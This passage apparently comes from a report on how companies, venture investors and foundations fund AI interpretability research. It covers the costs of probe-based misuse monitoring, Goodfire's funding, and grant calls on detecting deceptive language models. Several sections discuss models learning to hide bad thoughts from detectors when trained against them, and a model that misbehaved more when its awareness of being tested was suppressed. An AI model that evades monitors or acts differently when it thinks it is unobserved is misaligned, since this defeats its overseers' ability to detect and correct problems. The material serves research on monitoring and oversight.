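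Planning documents could undermine the answer if they tied the team's size to its contribution to products, or showed that managers had refused proposals for ambitious work before the team lost faith in it. Uneven standards would also count against the answer, for example if the team kept its cyberattack probes for Gemini after a simpler method had matched them, but rejected reverse-engineering for failing to beat a simpler method.

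## What AI companies gain from interpretability

Even a research team that chooses its own projects needs executives to approve its budget. Interpretability can save a company money, help it sell its models, attract staff and improve its standing with the public and governments. These gains give companies reasons to fund different kinds of research.

### Cheaper monitoring

AI companies check conversations for attempts to misuse their models, for example to make weapons or attack computer systems. One way is to have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár and colleagues warn that this could double the cost of running a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe costs much less because it reuses activations the first model has already computed.

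*Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), estimates that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, and Gemma 3 27B itself needs about 54 billion.

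The table uses these figures to compare four ways of monitoring the model. The calculation for the combined system assumes that the probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the second model, as Anthropic's probe did in a trial on real traffic.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Addition to the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Probe, with a 4-billion-parameter model checking 5.5% of traffic | 440 million | 0.8% |
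| 4-billion-parameter model reading everything | 8 billion | 15% |
| Second copy of the 27-billion-parameter model reading everything | 54 billion | 100% |

The probe takes about 21,000 times less computation than the small model, so the second model accounts for nearly all of the combined system's computation.

Anthropic's December 2025 trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports this estimate. If the company's previous monitoring system uses 100 units of computation, a single larger classifier that reads whole exchanges uses 150, and a small language model that passes suspicious cases to a bigger one uses 27.8. Replacing the small model with a probe reduces this to 3.5. The eightfold saving over the two language models is a better measure of the probe's contribution than the fortyfold saving over the single classifier that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise. Anthropic had earlier reported that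 monitoring increased its computation by 23%. If the 100 units correspond to that 23%, the new system adds about 0.8%.

The overhead of monitoring a model can be much higher than a count of operations suggests. For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, researchers at the AI developer Reflection AI built a probe that adds only about 0.0015% to the operations of the model it monitors. When the probe shared a GPU with the model and 64 people were using the model, the system produced 4.8% less text per second. It also held back each token until the probe had scored it, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but this meant adding a fifth GPU to the four that ran the model.

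Monitoring can require substantial computing power even when its first stage requires little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which activation classifiers check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and tool use over a whole session. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. That amount could depend heavily on the quality of the first stage, since a probe with fewer false alarms would give the investigators less to read.

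Savings also matter only if the probe is accurate enough. Reflection AI's probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions, while the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. But the probe had trained on over a million labelled passages, and Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On ordinary coding sessions, the probe's false alarm rate was 0.56%, compared with 0.09% or less for three language models, which judged each session as a whole. Combining the two kinds of monitor may work best. Kramár and colleagues found that a probe backed by Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

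Cheaper monitoring gives companies a reason to fund pragmatic research. Cunningham and colleagues improved their probe by changing how they trained it and giving it input from more layers, without needing to know which concepts it relied on. Of the gains from interpretability, cheaper monitoring has the clearest link to products. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini, and OpenAI requires its new monitoring for training runs in which its most capable models use tools.

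### Debugging and better models

A company that knows why its model misbehaves can correct the cause instead of trying one training change after another. At Anthropic, explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations led researchers to the faulty training examples behind its Russian answers. When debugging, companies want the method that finds the cause soonest, so this incentive mostly supports pragmatic work. Amodei hopes ambitious work will eventually let developers scan a model for many problems at once.

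Amodei also warns against using such a scan too freely in training, because he wants it to be an independent check on what that training produced. If a company trained a model directly to produce good scan results, the model might learn to do so while still having the problems the scan is meant to detect. Even repeatedly using the results to adjust training would gradually make them less informative.

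Commercial and safety goals can conflict over how to use a detector for bad behaviour. The detector is attractive as a training tool because it takes little compute and scores every token, but using it that way could ruin it as a safety test. Reflection AI's researchers plan to investigate whether probe scores can help train models. They acknowledge that nobody has established how well their probe would work on a model trying to evade it, particularly after such training.

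### Customers who need explanations

Some customers can't use a model whose decisions they can't explain. Amodei's example is mortgage lenders, who must by law be able to explain their decisions. He writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations, but he names no product or customer. He then tells competitors to invest more in interpretability if they don't want this to happen. The passage is therefore partly an attempt to persuade rivals, and it would serve that purpose even if Anthropic expected little revenue from interpretability.

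The research that such customers would pay for depends on what kind of explanation they will accept. To learn the real reason its model rejected an applicant, a lender needs a reliable account of the model's computation, which is close to the ambitious goal. A post hoc explanation is far easier to produce, and it is enough if the lender only needs a plausible reason to put in a letter. Legal duties will largely decide which the lender buys.

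Amodei mentions two other markets. Companies in safety-critical industries want to know how badly a model could go wrong. Ambitious research is more useful to them, because a serious error could come from a part of the network that nobody has explained. Scientists want to understand what models have learned about DNA and proteins, and a partial explanation can be valuable to them if it reveals something new about biology.

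### Recruitment

Amodei also uses his essay to recruit. He urges neuroscientists to consider the field, says it is an ideal time to join, and mentions open posts on Anthropic's interpretability team. If Nanda and colleagues are right that interpretability attracts people who enjoy basic science, a company can compete for them by letting them do basic research and publish the results. Companies could therefore fund ambitious research to attract recruits, even if no product team would pay for it.

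A reputation for safety can also attract staff who work on other things. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, reports that Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. Coxon later told a newspaper that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed to the reputation.

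### Standing with the public, investors and governments

Research that outsiders can easily understand improves a company's public image the most. Many people could enjoy a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, but few would notice a better way to train a probe. The bridge demonstration came out of Anthropic's ambitious programme, which may have benefited from the public interest, although such interest rewards striking results more than complete ones.

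Anthropic has also used interpretability to appeal to investors. When it announced a large funding round in May 2026, it promised the money would support safety and interpretability, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That promise could cover either kind of research.

Anthropic's legal structure gives it some freedom to fund work that doesn't increase profits. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders will also control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors would find it hard to force cuts to research. But neither arrangement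 obliges Anthropic to fund interpretability, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Amodei argues that governments shouldn't require companies to run interpretability tests, because the methods are so new that lawmakers wouldn't know what to ask for. He prefers a rule requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such a rule would favour practical tests on finished models. It would also benefit companies that already have an interpretability team, whether or not the team's tests find many problems.

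Amodei also uses interpretability to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. He believes a lead of one or two years over China would give researchers time to develop better interpretability tools before AI becomes extremely powerful. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but Amodei says he has long supported these limits because he wants democracies to stay ahead.

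### The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing means using safety research to make a company look safer than it is. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made an early version of the safety-washing charge against interpretability in a 2023 essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Segerie argued that interpretability research could do harm overall, partly by giving people a false sense of control over AI.

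If a company shows that it can find a concept inside its model and strengthen or weaken that concept, people may conclude that the company understands the model and can control it. They may then object less when the company releases a more powerful model. This could be harmful because the demonstration may reveal very little of what the model does.

The State of AI argues that Anthropic's warnings that AI could destroy humanity have cost the company little and have helped to distinguish it from competitors. The site contrasts these warnings with the risks listed in a share prospectus, for which a company is legally liable. Interpretability research costs more than a warning because it needs salaries and computing power. But even a large team would be a small expense for Anthropic, whose revenue for the third quarter of 2026 Mowshowitz puts at $16.8 billion. Having such a team is therefore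 weak evidence that a company would accept serious losses for safety.

One argument that companies care about more than appearances is that they publish unflattering findings they could have kept private. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious weaknesses in Anthropic's previous monitoring system, and say that experts found ways to defeat a later version on a wide range of questions about weapons. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defences.

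These disclosures required little sacrifice, though. Cunningham and colleagues described the weaknesses in a paper that also presented a better system, and Anthropic still released Sonnet 4.5. Admitting a fault can even increase trust. It would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if a company canceled a release because of a finding about a model's internals. OpenAI made a real sacrifice in 2026 when it paused some of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. But it did so because of a security incident and signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, and it doesn't attribute either to interpretability research.

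Defenders can also accept that companies fund research to improve their reputation and still welcome the research. OpenAI's small weight-sparse models have no obvious commercial use, but other scientists can learn from them whatever the company's reasons for funding them. However, a company seeking a good reputation only has to fund good research if it needs to impress experts who can recognise a weak result, since an attractive demonstration is a cheaper way to impress other people.

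Amodei suggests that interpretability is the most likely source of conclusive evidence that AI is dangerous. He thinks such evidence might just be enough to make companies slow down, so a company that funds the research could be risking its own business. But its employees would probably see the evidence first, and outsiders couldn't look for it in a closed model.

AI companies have publicly described several commercial and reputational motives for interpretability research, which is good evidence that they have them. The evidence that these motives change the research is strongest for monitoring, where researchers designed probes for particular products. Showing that a company approved a project to help its recruitment or reputation would require budgets or internal memos.

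The critics' central claim, that interpretability research makes people too confident in a company, also lacks direct evidence. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same safety record for a model and adding, for one group only, a description of impressive interpretability work that had no bearing on the model's risks. If that group was more willing to approve the model's release, the work would have made the company look safer than the evidence justified.

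## Venture-funded interpretability companies

A large AI company can fund interpretability research with revenue from its models, but a startup has to raise money before it has much to sell. Investors usually buy shares in a small seed round and then, if the company does well, in larger rounds called Series A, Series B and so on. Each round pays for a limited period of work, and before the money runs out, the company needs either enough revenue to support itself or a result that persuades investors to fund the next round.

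Staged funding lets investors stop paying if the research disappoints, and it encourages researchers to choose projects that will produce something impressive before the deadline. But investors expect many startups to fail, so they look for companies that could become enormously valuable. If a company has a one-in-ten chance of multiplying their money by ten and otherwise returns nothing, they only break even on average. A startup that promised slightly better probes would struggle to raise much on those terms. Venture finance can therefore reward both quick practical results and very ambitious claims.

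### Goodfire's three rounds

Goodfire, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, raised $207 million in about 18 months. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, previously founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team.

| Round | Amount | Lead investor | Main promise | Results offered as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed | Tools that let developers debug and edit models | None |
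| Series A, April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Ember, a platform meant to work with any model | Biological concepts extracted from Evo 2, a DNA model |
| Series B, February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | "Intentional design" of models, and scientific discovery | Half as many hallucinations in a language model; a new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers |

Goodfire's first funding announcement described a product for developers in general. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, compared the product to brain surgery on a model and said it could reduce the need for retraining and trial-and-error prompting. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* kept this idea and added "targeted initiatives with frontier model developers". Anthropic was among the investors.

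By the third round, the company was offering something closer to a partnership. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a "model design environment" that its staff use for their own research and alongside selected customers, and says the company is starting to put more effort into how models are trained. It does not mention Ember. One plausible reason for the change is that editing a finished model was hard to sell. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, prompting steered models far better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did, which gave developers little reason to pay for a new tool. Goodfire doesn't give this explanation, and the new direction predates the funding round. Eric Ho, the chief executive, had already listed intentional design and scientific discovery among the company's aims in a 2025 essay, *On Optimism for Interpretability*.

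Goodfire probably raised its Series B because it could get a good price, rather than because it was running out of money. It announced the round only ten months after its $50 million Series A, which would pay for 100 person-years of work if each researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing power. The lead investors in both rounds already knew the company. Menlo had joined the seed round before it led the Series A, and B Capital had joined the Series A before it led the Series B, so both could judge the research more closely than an outsider reading the announcements.

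### Research that could repay the investors

The Series B valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion. An investor who bought in at that price and wants a tenfold return needs the company to be worth $12.5 billion. If buyers value the company at ten times its yearly sales, it needs revenue of $1.25 billion a year. These figures ignore dilution, which reduces each investor's percentage stake when the company issues new shares. If later rounds left the investor with 70% of the original stake, the company would have to be worth about $17.9 billion.

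None of the three announcements gives a revenue figure. The notes to *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, mention a first wave of "blue-chip customers". Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners.

Monitoring is probably the easiest product to sell, but building a business of that size on it would be difficult. Probes need little computing power, researchers publish the methods, and the biggest AI companies already make their own. The better market may be businesses that adapt open-weight models. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Ho, lists uses such as explaining decisions, meeting safety rules and removing political bias from models trained abroad.

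A single success in scientific discovery could earn more. Goodfire found its Alzheimer's biomarkers by examining a model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes work. A reliable early test for Alzheimer's could be extremely valuable. But the biomarkers would first have to be validated in patients, which takes years, and Goodfire would presumably have to share the proceeds with whoever owns the model and the data.

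The most money is in training leading models. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in about $1.25 billion a week, so a method that made such a company's models even a few per cent more valuable could repay Goodfire's investors. But in a February 2026 forum discussion under *themanxloiner's shortform*, McGrath called the leading AI companies "terrible customers". He said any of them would want exclusive rights, so a deal would have to be enormous. A price that high would give the company a strong reason to do the work itself, and Goodfire could hardly install its methods without revealing how they worked.

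One critic in the discussion replied that an AI company could avoid most of these problems by buying Goodfire. By November, The Information was reporting that OpenAI had explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. That price would have given Series B investors about four times their money in under a year, regardless of Goodfire's revenue. Mowshowitz (2026) relays in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

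The prospect of selling the company changes which research is worth funding. A buyer may want the researchers and their knowledge, so research with no foreseeable product can still make money for investors. The Information reported Sam Altman's interest in Nick Cammarata's neuron research, which is consistent with this because that research is some of the most ambitious work at Goodfire.

Goodfire works inside OpenAI as one of its four outside assessors. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that the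 assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. Even with better access, Goodfire would have a conflict of interest, since OpenAI could become a major customer even if it never buys the company.

### Training a model with interpretability tools

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, McGrath proposes using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath compares this to steering a bus by looking in a fogged-up rear-view mirror.

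To illustrate the alternative, McGrath uses a text that solves arithmetic problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Training works by computing a gradient, which indicates how to change the model to fit the example better. Goodfire scores each SAE feature by how much the gradient involves it:

score = average over tokens of *a* × (*d* · *g*)

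Here *a* is how active the feature is at a token, *d* is the feature's direction and *g* is the gradient with respect to the activations at that token. The scores pick out features for arithmetic and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then keep only the arithmetic.

The obvious method, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails because the model learns to represent pirate speech another way. McGrath says other algorithms can avoid this by working with what the training data rewards. Goodfire calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient.

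Critics fear that a model will find a way around those algorithms too. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, another forum discussion from 2026, cites "The Most Forbidden Technique", a warning that if developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have the same thought in a form the detector misses. One participant suggested that selecting parts of a gradient might be different from penalising thoughts. Another answered that it would help only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every part, because otherwise the training pressure would move to the parts they did not understand. This objection applies to SAEs, because they fail to reproduce part of every activation.

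The critics also share Amodei's worry about losing an independent check. Developers who train a model to behave well can still check its written reasoning for problems. If they train on the reasoning too, they can still check the activations, but training on the activations as well would leave them no independent check.

Goodfire's main experimental reply concerns hallucinations. Its researchers trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with rewards set by a probe that read the activations of a frozen copy of the model. Because the copy never changed, the model could earn a higher reward only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its own activations. Hallucinations fell by half, and the method kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe still detected hallucinations when the researchers applied it to the trained model itself.

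That result is encouraging, but it covers one behaviour and one unusually safe design. The frozen copy removed the direct reward for hiding something in the activations, the outcome critics fear most. The model could still have learned to phrase false statements in ways the probe missed. A model with a goal to conceal would be a harder test than one that only makes mistakes.

McGrath also proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs methods that use few resources, such as SAEs, whereas a developer could devote far more resources to a single thorough check before release, perhaps using AI agents that investigate the model. He admits that the two sets of tools may share assumptions about how models represent concepts, and so may fail together. In the discussion on themanxloiner's page, he said he would support using these techniques on a leading model only after finding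 a strong solution to this problem.

Neel Nanda's *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends this research, though not necessarily its use in leading models. All training rewards an imperfect measure of what developers want, and Nanda sees no principled reason to allow this for behaviour but not for activations. Some goals may also be easier to specify using a model's internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason rather than because the model thinks someone is watching.

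Nanda considers some methods riskier than others. Developers who train a model against one fixed probe can probably train a new probe afterwards that works, but if they keep retraining the probe as the model changes, they may end up with a model that no probe can read. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as the final check that critics want to protect.

The two sides disagree most about whether companies would adopt the techniques. Nanda expected that no leading company would add them to its training system soon without a large benefit, because doing so would be too awkward. A commenter replied that adding a probe would take a few days at most, and Nanda conceded that using a probe only to set rewards would be easier than he had suggested. Another commenter predicted that companies would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved that it hid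 bad behaviour, and called this an inverted burden of proof.

That prediction makes Goodfire's commercial interest relevant. One participant in the earlier discussion said the lab's whole value lay in measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. Nanda thought that training was only one of several directions and not crucial to Goodfire's profits, and McGrath agreed. The critic was unconvinced, noting that Goodfire had asked employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. McGrath answered that these were no longer part of its standard paperwork. Outsiders can still check the science without relying on the company. Nanda notes that a junior researcher could test whether a given method makes a model hide things, and this could be done with open-weight models.

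### Other companies

Several smaller startups have tied interpretability to different products. Martian sells a router, which sends each request to the language model likely to answer it well at a low cost. Its researchers also publish mechanistic interpretability research, including a study of transferring steering vectors from one model to another. Customers can easily tell whether the router saves them money. But it could do so without anyone understanding the models, so good sales would be weak evidence of the research's quality.

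Guide Labs builds language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. Its Steerling-8B, released in 2026, has 8 billion parameters and passes its computation through a layer of concepts that people can inspect and adjust. This approach is closer to OpenAI's weight-sparse models than to Goodfire's analysis of existing models. The model is both the research and the product, so the company has to persuade customers to switch models, which is hard if a rival model performs better.

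Leap Laboratories has moved from explaining AI models towards helping scientists. It trains models on a scientist's data and uses interpretability to extract patterns the scientist may have missed. Goodfire has a similar aim but often starts with large models that other organisations have trained. In both cases, the customer pays for a discovery about the world, so a partial explanation of the model is enough if it leads to one.

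### Basic research on investors' money

Goodfire says it still invests in foundational research. Of seven papers on its website from February 11 to May 4, 2026, it labels five applied and two fundamental. Counting papers is a crude measure of effort, and the applied papers include safety studies as well as work on genetics and materials.

Cammarata's essay is the clearest case of basic research at a venture-funded company. He spent many months studying individual neurons, and he retrained versions of an early image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. When he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He acknowledges that the exact shares depend on what counts as one job.

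Other researchers disagree about how significant this is. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. His estimate could be right even if researchers knew what most neurons respond to, provided that most of what a model does depends on how the neurons work together.

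Foundations and governments pay for basic interpretability research, so it is hard to argue that only investors would have funded this project, though a grant committee might well have turned it down because it was long and open-ended, challenged a widely held view, and promised no product. Investors clearly added scale. Ho guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and at $500,000 a year each, the Series B alone could have employed all of them for two years. Goodfire has never been short of money and had to choose between basic research and its customers. If that happened, what it cut first would show how committed its investors are to the science.

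## Philanthropic grants

A foundation doesn't need its money back, so it can pay for research that no company or investor has a reason to fund, such as theory with no foreseeable product. But a researcher still has to persuade a few grant officers, who have often decided what they want to fund before any proposal arrives.

Many foundations announce what they want in a call for proposals. Staff can reject a proposal that breaks the eligibility rules, however good the science is. The size of a grant determines whether the recipient can hire a doctoral student or start an organisation, and its length determines how soon the recipient needs results. Reviewers choose among the eligible proposals, and they find it easiest to judge work like their own. A researcher who hopes for a second grant will keep in mind what impressed the people who awarded the first.

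### Schmidt Sciences' pilot on deception

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, the foundation for which Sharkey and colleagues wrote their broad review, invited proposals for a much narrower pilot programme. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The programme covered detecting deceptive behaviour in language models, steering models to be more truthful, and applying either technique, for example in teams of people and AI systems.

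For detection, the foundation defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If its activations also represent Sydney as the capital, the model is mistaken, but if they represent Canberra, it is deceiving the user. Checking the answer against an atlas can't distinguish the two cases. A researcher needs evidence of what the model represents as true, which requires more understanding of the model than many monitoring tasks do.

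The call is otherwise strongly pragmatic. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights. It excludes work on new training objectives for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) unless the researchers measure the effect on monitoring or steering, so a paper that only improved the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity would not qualify. It also excludes general-purpose auditing, scientific discovery and forecasts of how a model will generalize, unless the project tests their effect on detecting, steering or assessing deception. An academic with a method like Anthropic's natural language autoencoders would therefore need to add a deception experiment, which might redirect the research or only slightly lengthen the proposal.

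The grant terms are more generous than the scope. Overhead can take at most 10%, which leaves about $900,000 of the largest grant for research, enough to employ three people for three years at an assumed $100,000 per person per year. Recipients can also get computing time, credits for commercial models and help from software engineers. Schmidt Sciences also invites negative results that show where ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats interpretability methods. Some of the excluded topics may fit the foundation's broader 2026 call on trustworthy AI, which offered up to $5 million per project.

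Staff and outside reviewers judge each proposal, starting with its fit to the research agenda. Recipients then write interim and final reports and have meetings with programme officers that the foundation describes as "not evaluative". But the foundation says that signs of meaningful progress in the pilot may lead to a much larger investment. Each recipient therefore has a reason to produce a visible success on deception within three years, even if nobody grades the individual project.

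### Open Philanthropy's 21 areas

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which it published in early 2025, announced plans to spend about $40 million over five months on 21 areas of technical safety. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would last six months to two years.

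Seven of the areas were grouped under "model transparency", and an eighth, on rare misbehaviour, also depended on a model's internals. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and put a dagger beside those where it would set a high bar. It advised applicants who could choose between areas to avoid those with daggers. The table draws on that list and on the longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*. "White-box" techniques use a model's weights or activations.

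| Area | Priority | What Open Philanthropy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | Realistic tasks, with the strongest black-box methods as baselines |
| White-box estimation of rare misbehaviour | Star | Estimates of the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling |
| Activation monitoring | None | Probes that catch bad actions, with strong baselines |
| Finding feature representations | None | Methods that address a stated weakness of SAEs |
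| Toy models | None | Small networks that explain something about large ones, or that researchers can fully reverse-engineer |
| Interpretability benchmarks | None | Shared tests of progress |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | Small models that do more of their reasoning in words |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | New kinds of language model that are easier to understand |

The ranking tends to favor pragmatic work. The only star in the transparency group went to applications, where proposals had to include a comparison with black-box methods to be eligible. The dagger went to the approach that OpenAI took with its weight-sparse models later that year. Open Philanthropy assigned the dagger because it thought the topic had long had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and because it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones.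 The second reason concerns the reviewers rather than the research, and it didn't apply to OpenAI, which had its own specialists.

Open Philanthropy also wanted ambitious work that completely reverse-engineered more small networks, because the field might have drawn too many lessons from one famous example and its close relatives. Applicants in this area had to explain why a particular network would teach researchers something new and why they could expect to understand it, but they didn't have to beat a baseline.

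Open Philanthropy is similarly tolerant in its area on rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. Researchers might instead estimate the risk from the statistics of the model's activations. Open Philanthropy cites a comparison by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton in which a black-box sampling method did better than this activation approach. It nevertheless preferred the activation approach, which might work for behaviours too rare for the black-box method to find. By contrast, a proposal to Schmidt Sciences' pilot would have to aim to beat the black-box method.

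Open Philanthropy would accept a probe that performed worse than the baseline if combining the two beat the baseline alone, as a combination of Google's probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash later did. Schmidt Sciences does not explicitly allow for this, but it welcomes studies of the trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

### Who writes and reviews the calls

Open Philanthropy admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and was not an objective ranking. Jake Mendel, a programme officer on its technical team, used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The 2025 guide cites Mendel's work on the geometry of features among its reasons to look beyond SAEs. This shows how a reviewer's research interests can influence the wording of a call, though it isn't evidence of favouritism, since other researchers had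 raised similar problems.

MATS has also offered newcomers places on this team. It says a fellow might write part of a future call after a long literature review and conversations with outside experts. Those conversations should bring in other opinions, although the fellow's mentor will probably influence which experts the fellow thinks to approach.

### The grants that followed

MATS reports that Coefficient's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025. That is nearly four times the amount planned for the call, though the team probably made some of these grants outside it. The total doesn't show how much went to interpretability, or whether the starred areas received more than the rest.

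Individual grants cover a wider range of work than the stars suggest. Open Philanthropy recommended $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting language models at Northeastern University. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records that Open Philanthropy also recommended $1,557,000 in January 2025 for Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how a model's training data and architecture determine how it generalizes. The stated reason was that this work "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment", which is a far looser test than comparison with a baseline.

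Schmidt Sciences promised applicants to its interpretability pilot a decision in the summer of 2026. By October 28, it had not listed any awards from the pilot in its news, though it may have made grants without announcing them there.

Lists of grants can't show whether a call for proposals changed anyone's goals, because some winners would have done the same work anyway. What rejected applicants did next would be more informative. If they pursued their proposed projects with other money, the call mostly selected among existing plans, but if they switched to a starred topic and applied again, it changed their plans. Open Philanthropy asked every applicant for a 300-word expression of interest, so Coefficient should have the records to check this.

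### Small grants and long odds

Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, began with much smaller donors. This branch of mathematics relates what a model learns to the shape of the surrounding landscape of possible weights. In August 2023, Timaeus received $143,000 through Manifund, a platform where selected individuals give away money at their own discretion. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* names four people behind the grant, including Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS.

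Later that autumn the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, added $455,000. Both funders continued their support in 2024, and Coefficient gave about $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced it was merging into Resolution, a new organisation to which Coefficient had given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK government's AI Security Institute, according to *When you donate can matter more than where*.

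That essay treats the early grants like investments in a startup. If Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's funding, or $32 million, the $599,700 it raised in 2023 earned a 53-fold return. But this calculation measures success by later funding, all of which came from one funder. It is good evidence that small donors can sustain an unusual idea until a large foundation notices it, but it doesn't show whether the idea has made AI safer. Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example because it had done well, and an average return would have to include the unsuccessful grants.

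The Astera Institute supports Simplex, another research effort with long odds of success. Adam Shai, one of its founders, and his colleagues trained small networks on sequences produced by a hidden process. An ideal observer of such a sequence would keep a running estimate of the process's current state, and the researchers found that the networks' activations represented this estimate in a simple form. Simplex's theoretical approach was unusual, but Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder, knew of it and included working out how a network computes this estimate among the projects it suggested in 2025.

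Donations also support organisations that build tools. Transluce, a nonprofit co-founded by Jacob Steinhardt, develops open methods for examining AI systems. Like Goodfire, it assesses OpenAI's models, but it has no investors to repay. It still depends on OpenAI for access, which donors can't provide.

### New calls in 2026

Coefficient moved from listing research questions towards looking for people who would start organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders of AI safety initiatives, and its designers consider talent the main constraint. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists three sizes of funding:

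- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to more than $200 million to establish or expand one that could solve a central problem

Founders may propose ideas that aren't on Coefficient's list, but Coefficient automatically filters out submissions with no direct connection to catastrophic AI risks. It also wants founders to explain how their work would reduce those risks. A group that wants to reverse-engineer networks out of scientific curiosity would have trouble meeting that requirement, but a group that presented the same work as a way to detect deception might not.

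Schmidt Sciences has also made the safety of many AI systems acting together a priority. It manages the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which offers projects up to $1 million over one or two years. Interpretability now has to compete with this newer subject for Schmidt Sciences' attention.

Other funders have made it easier to propose something unexpected. Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, plans four rounds of grants a year. EA Funds launched a fund for transformative AI that accepts applications from anyone at any time. It expects many of its best grants to go to projects it "wouldn't have known to solicit".

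### Do a few funders make the field uniform?

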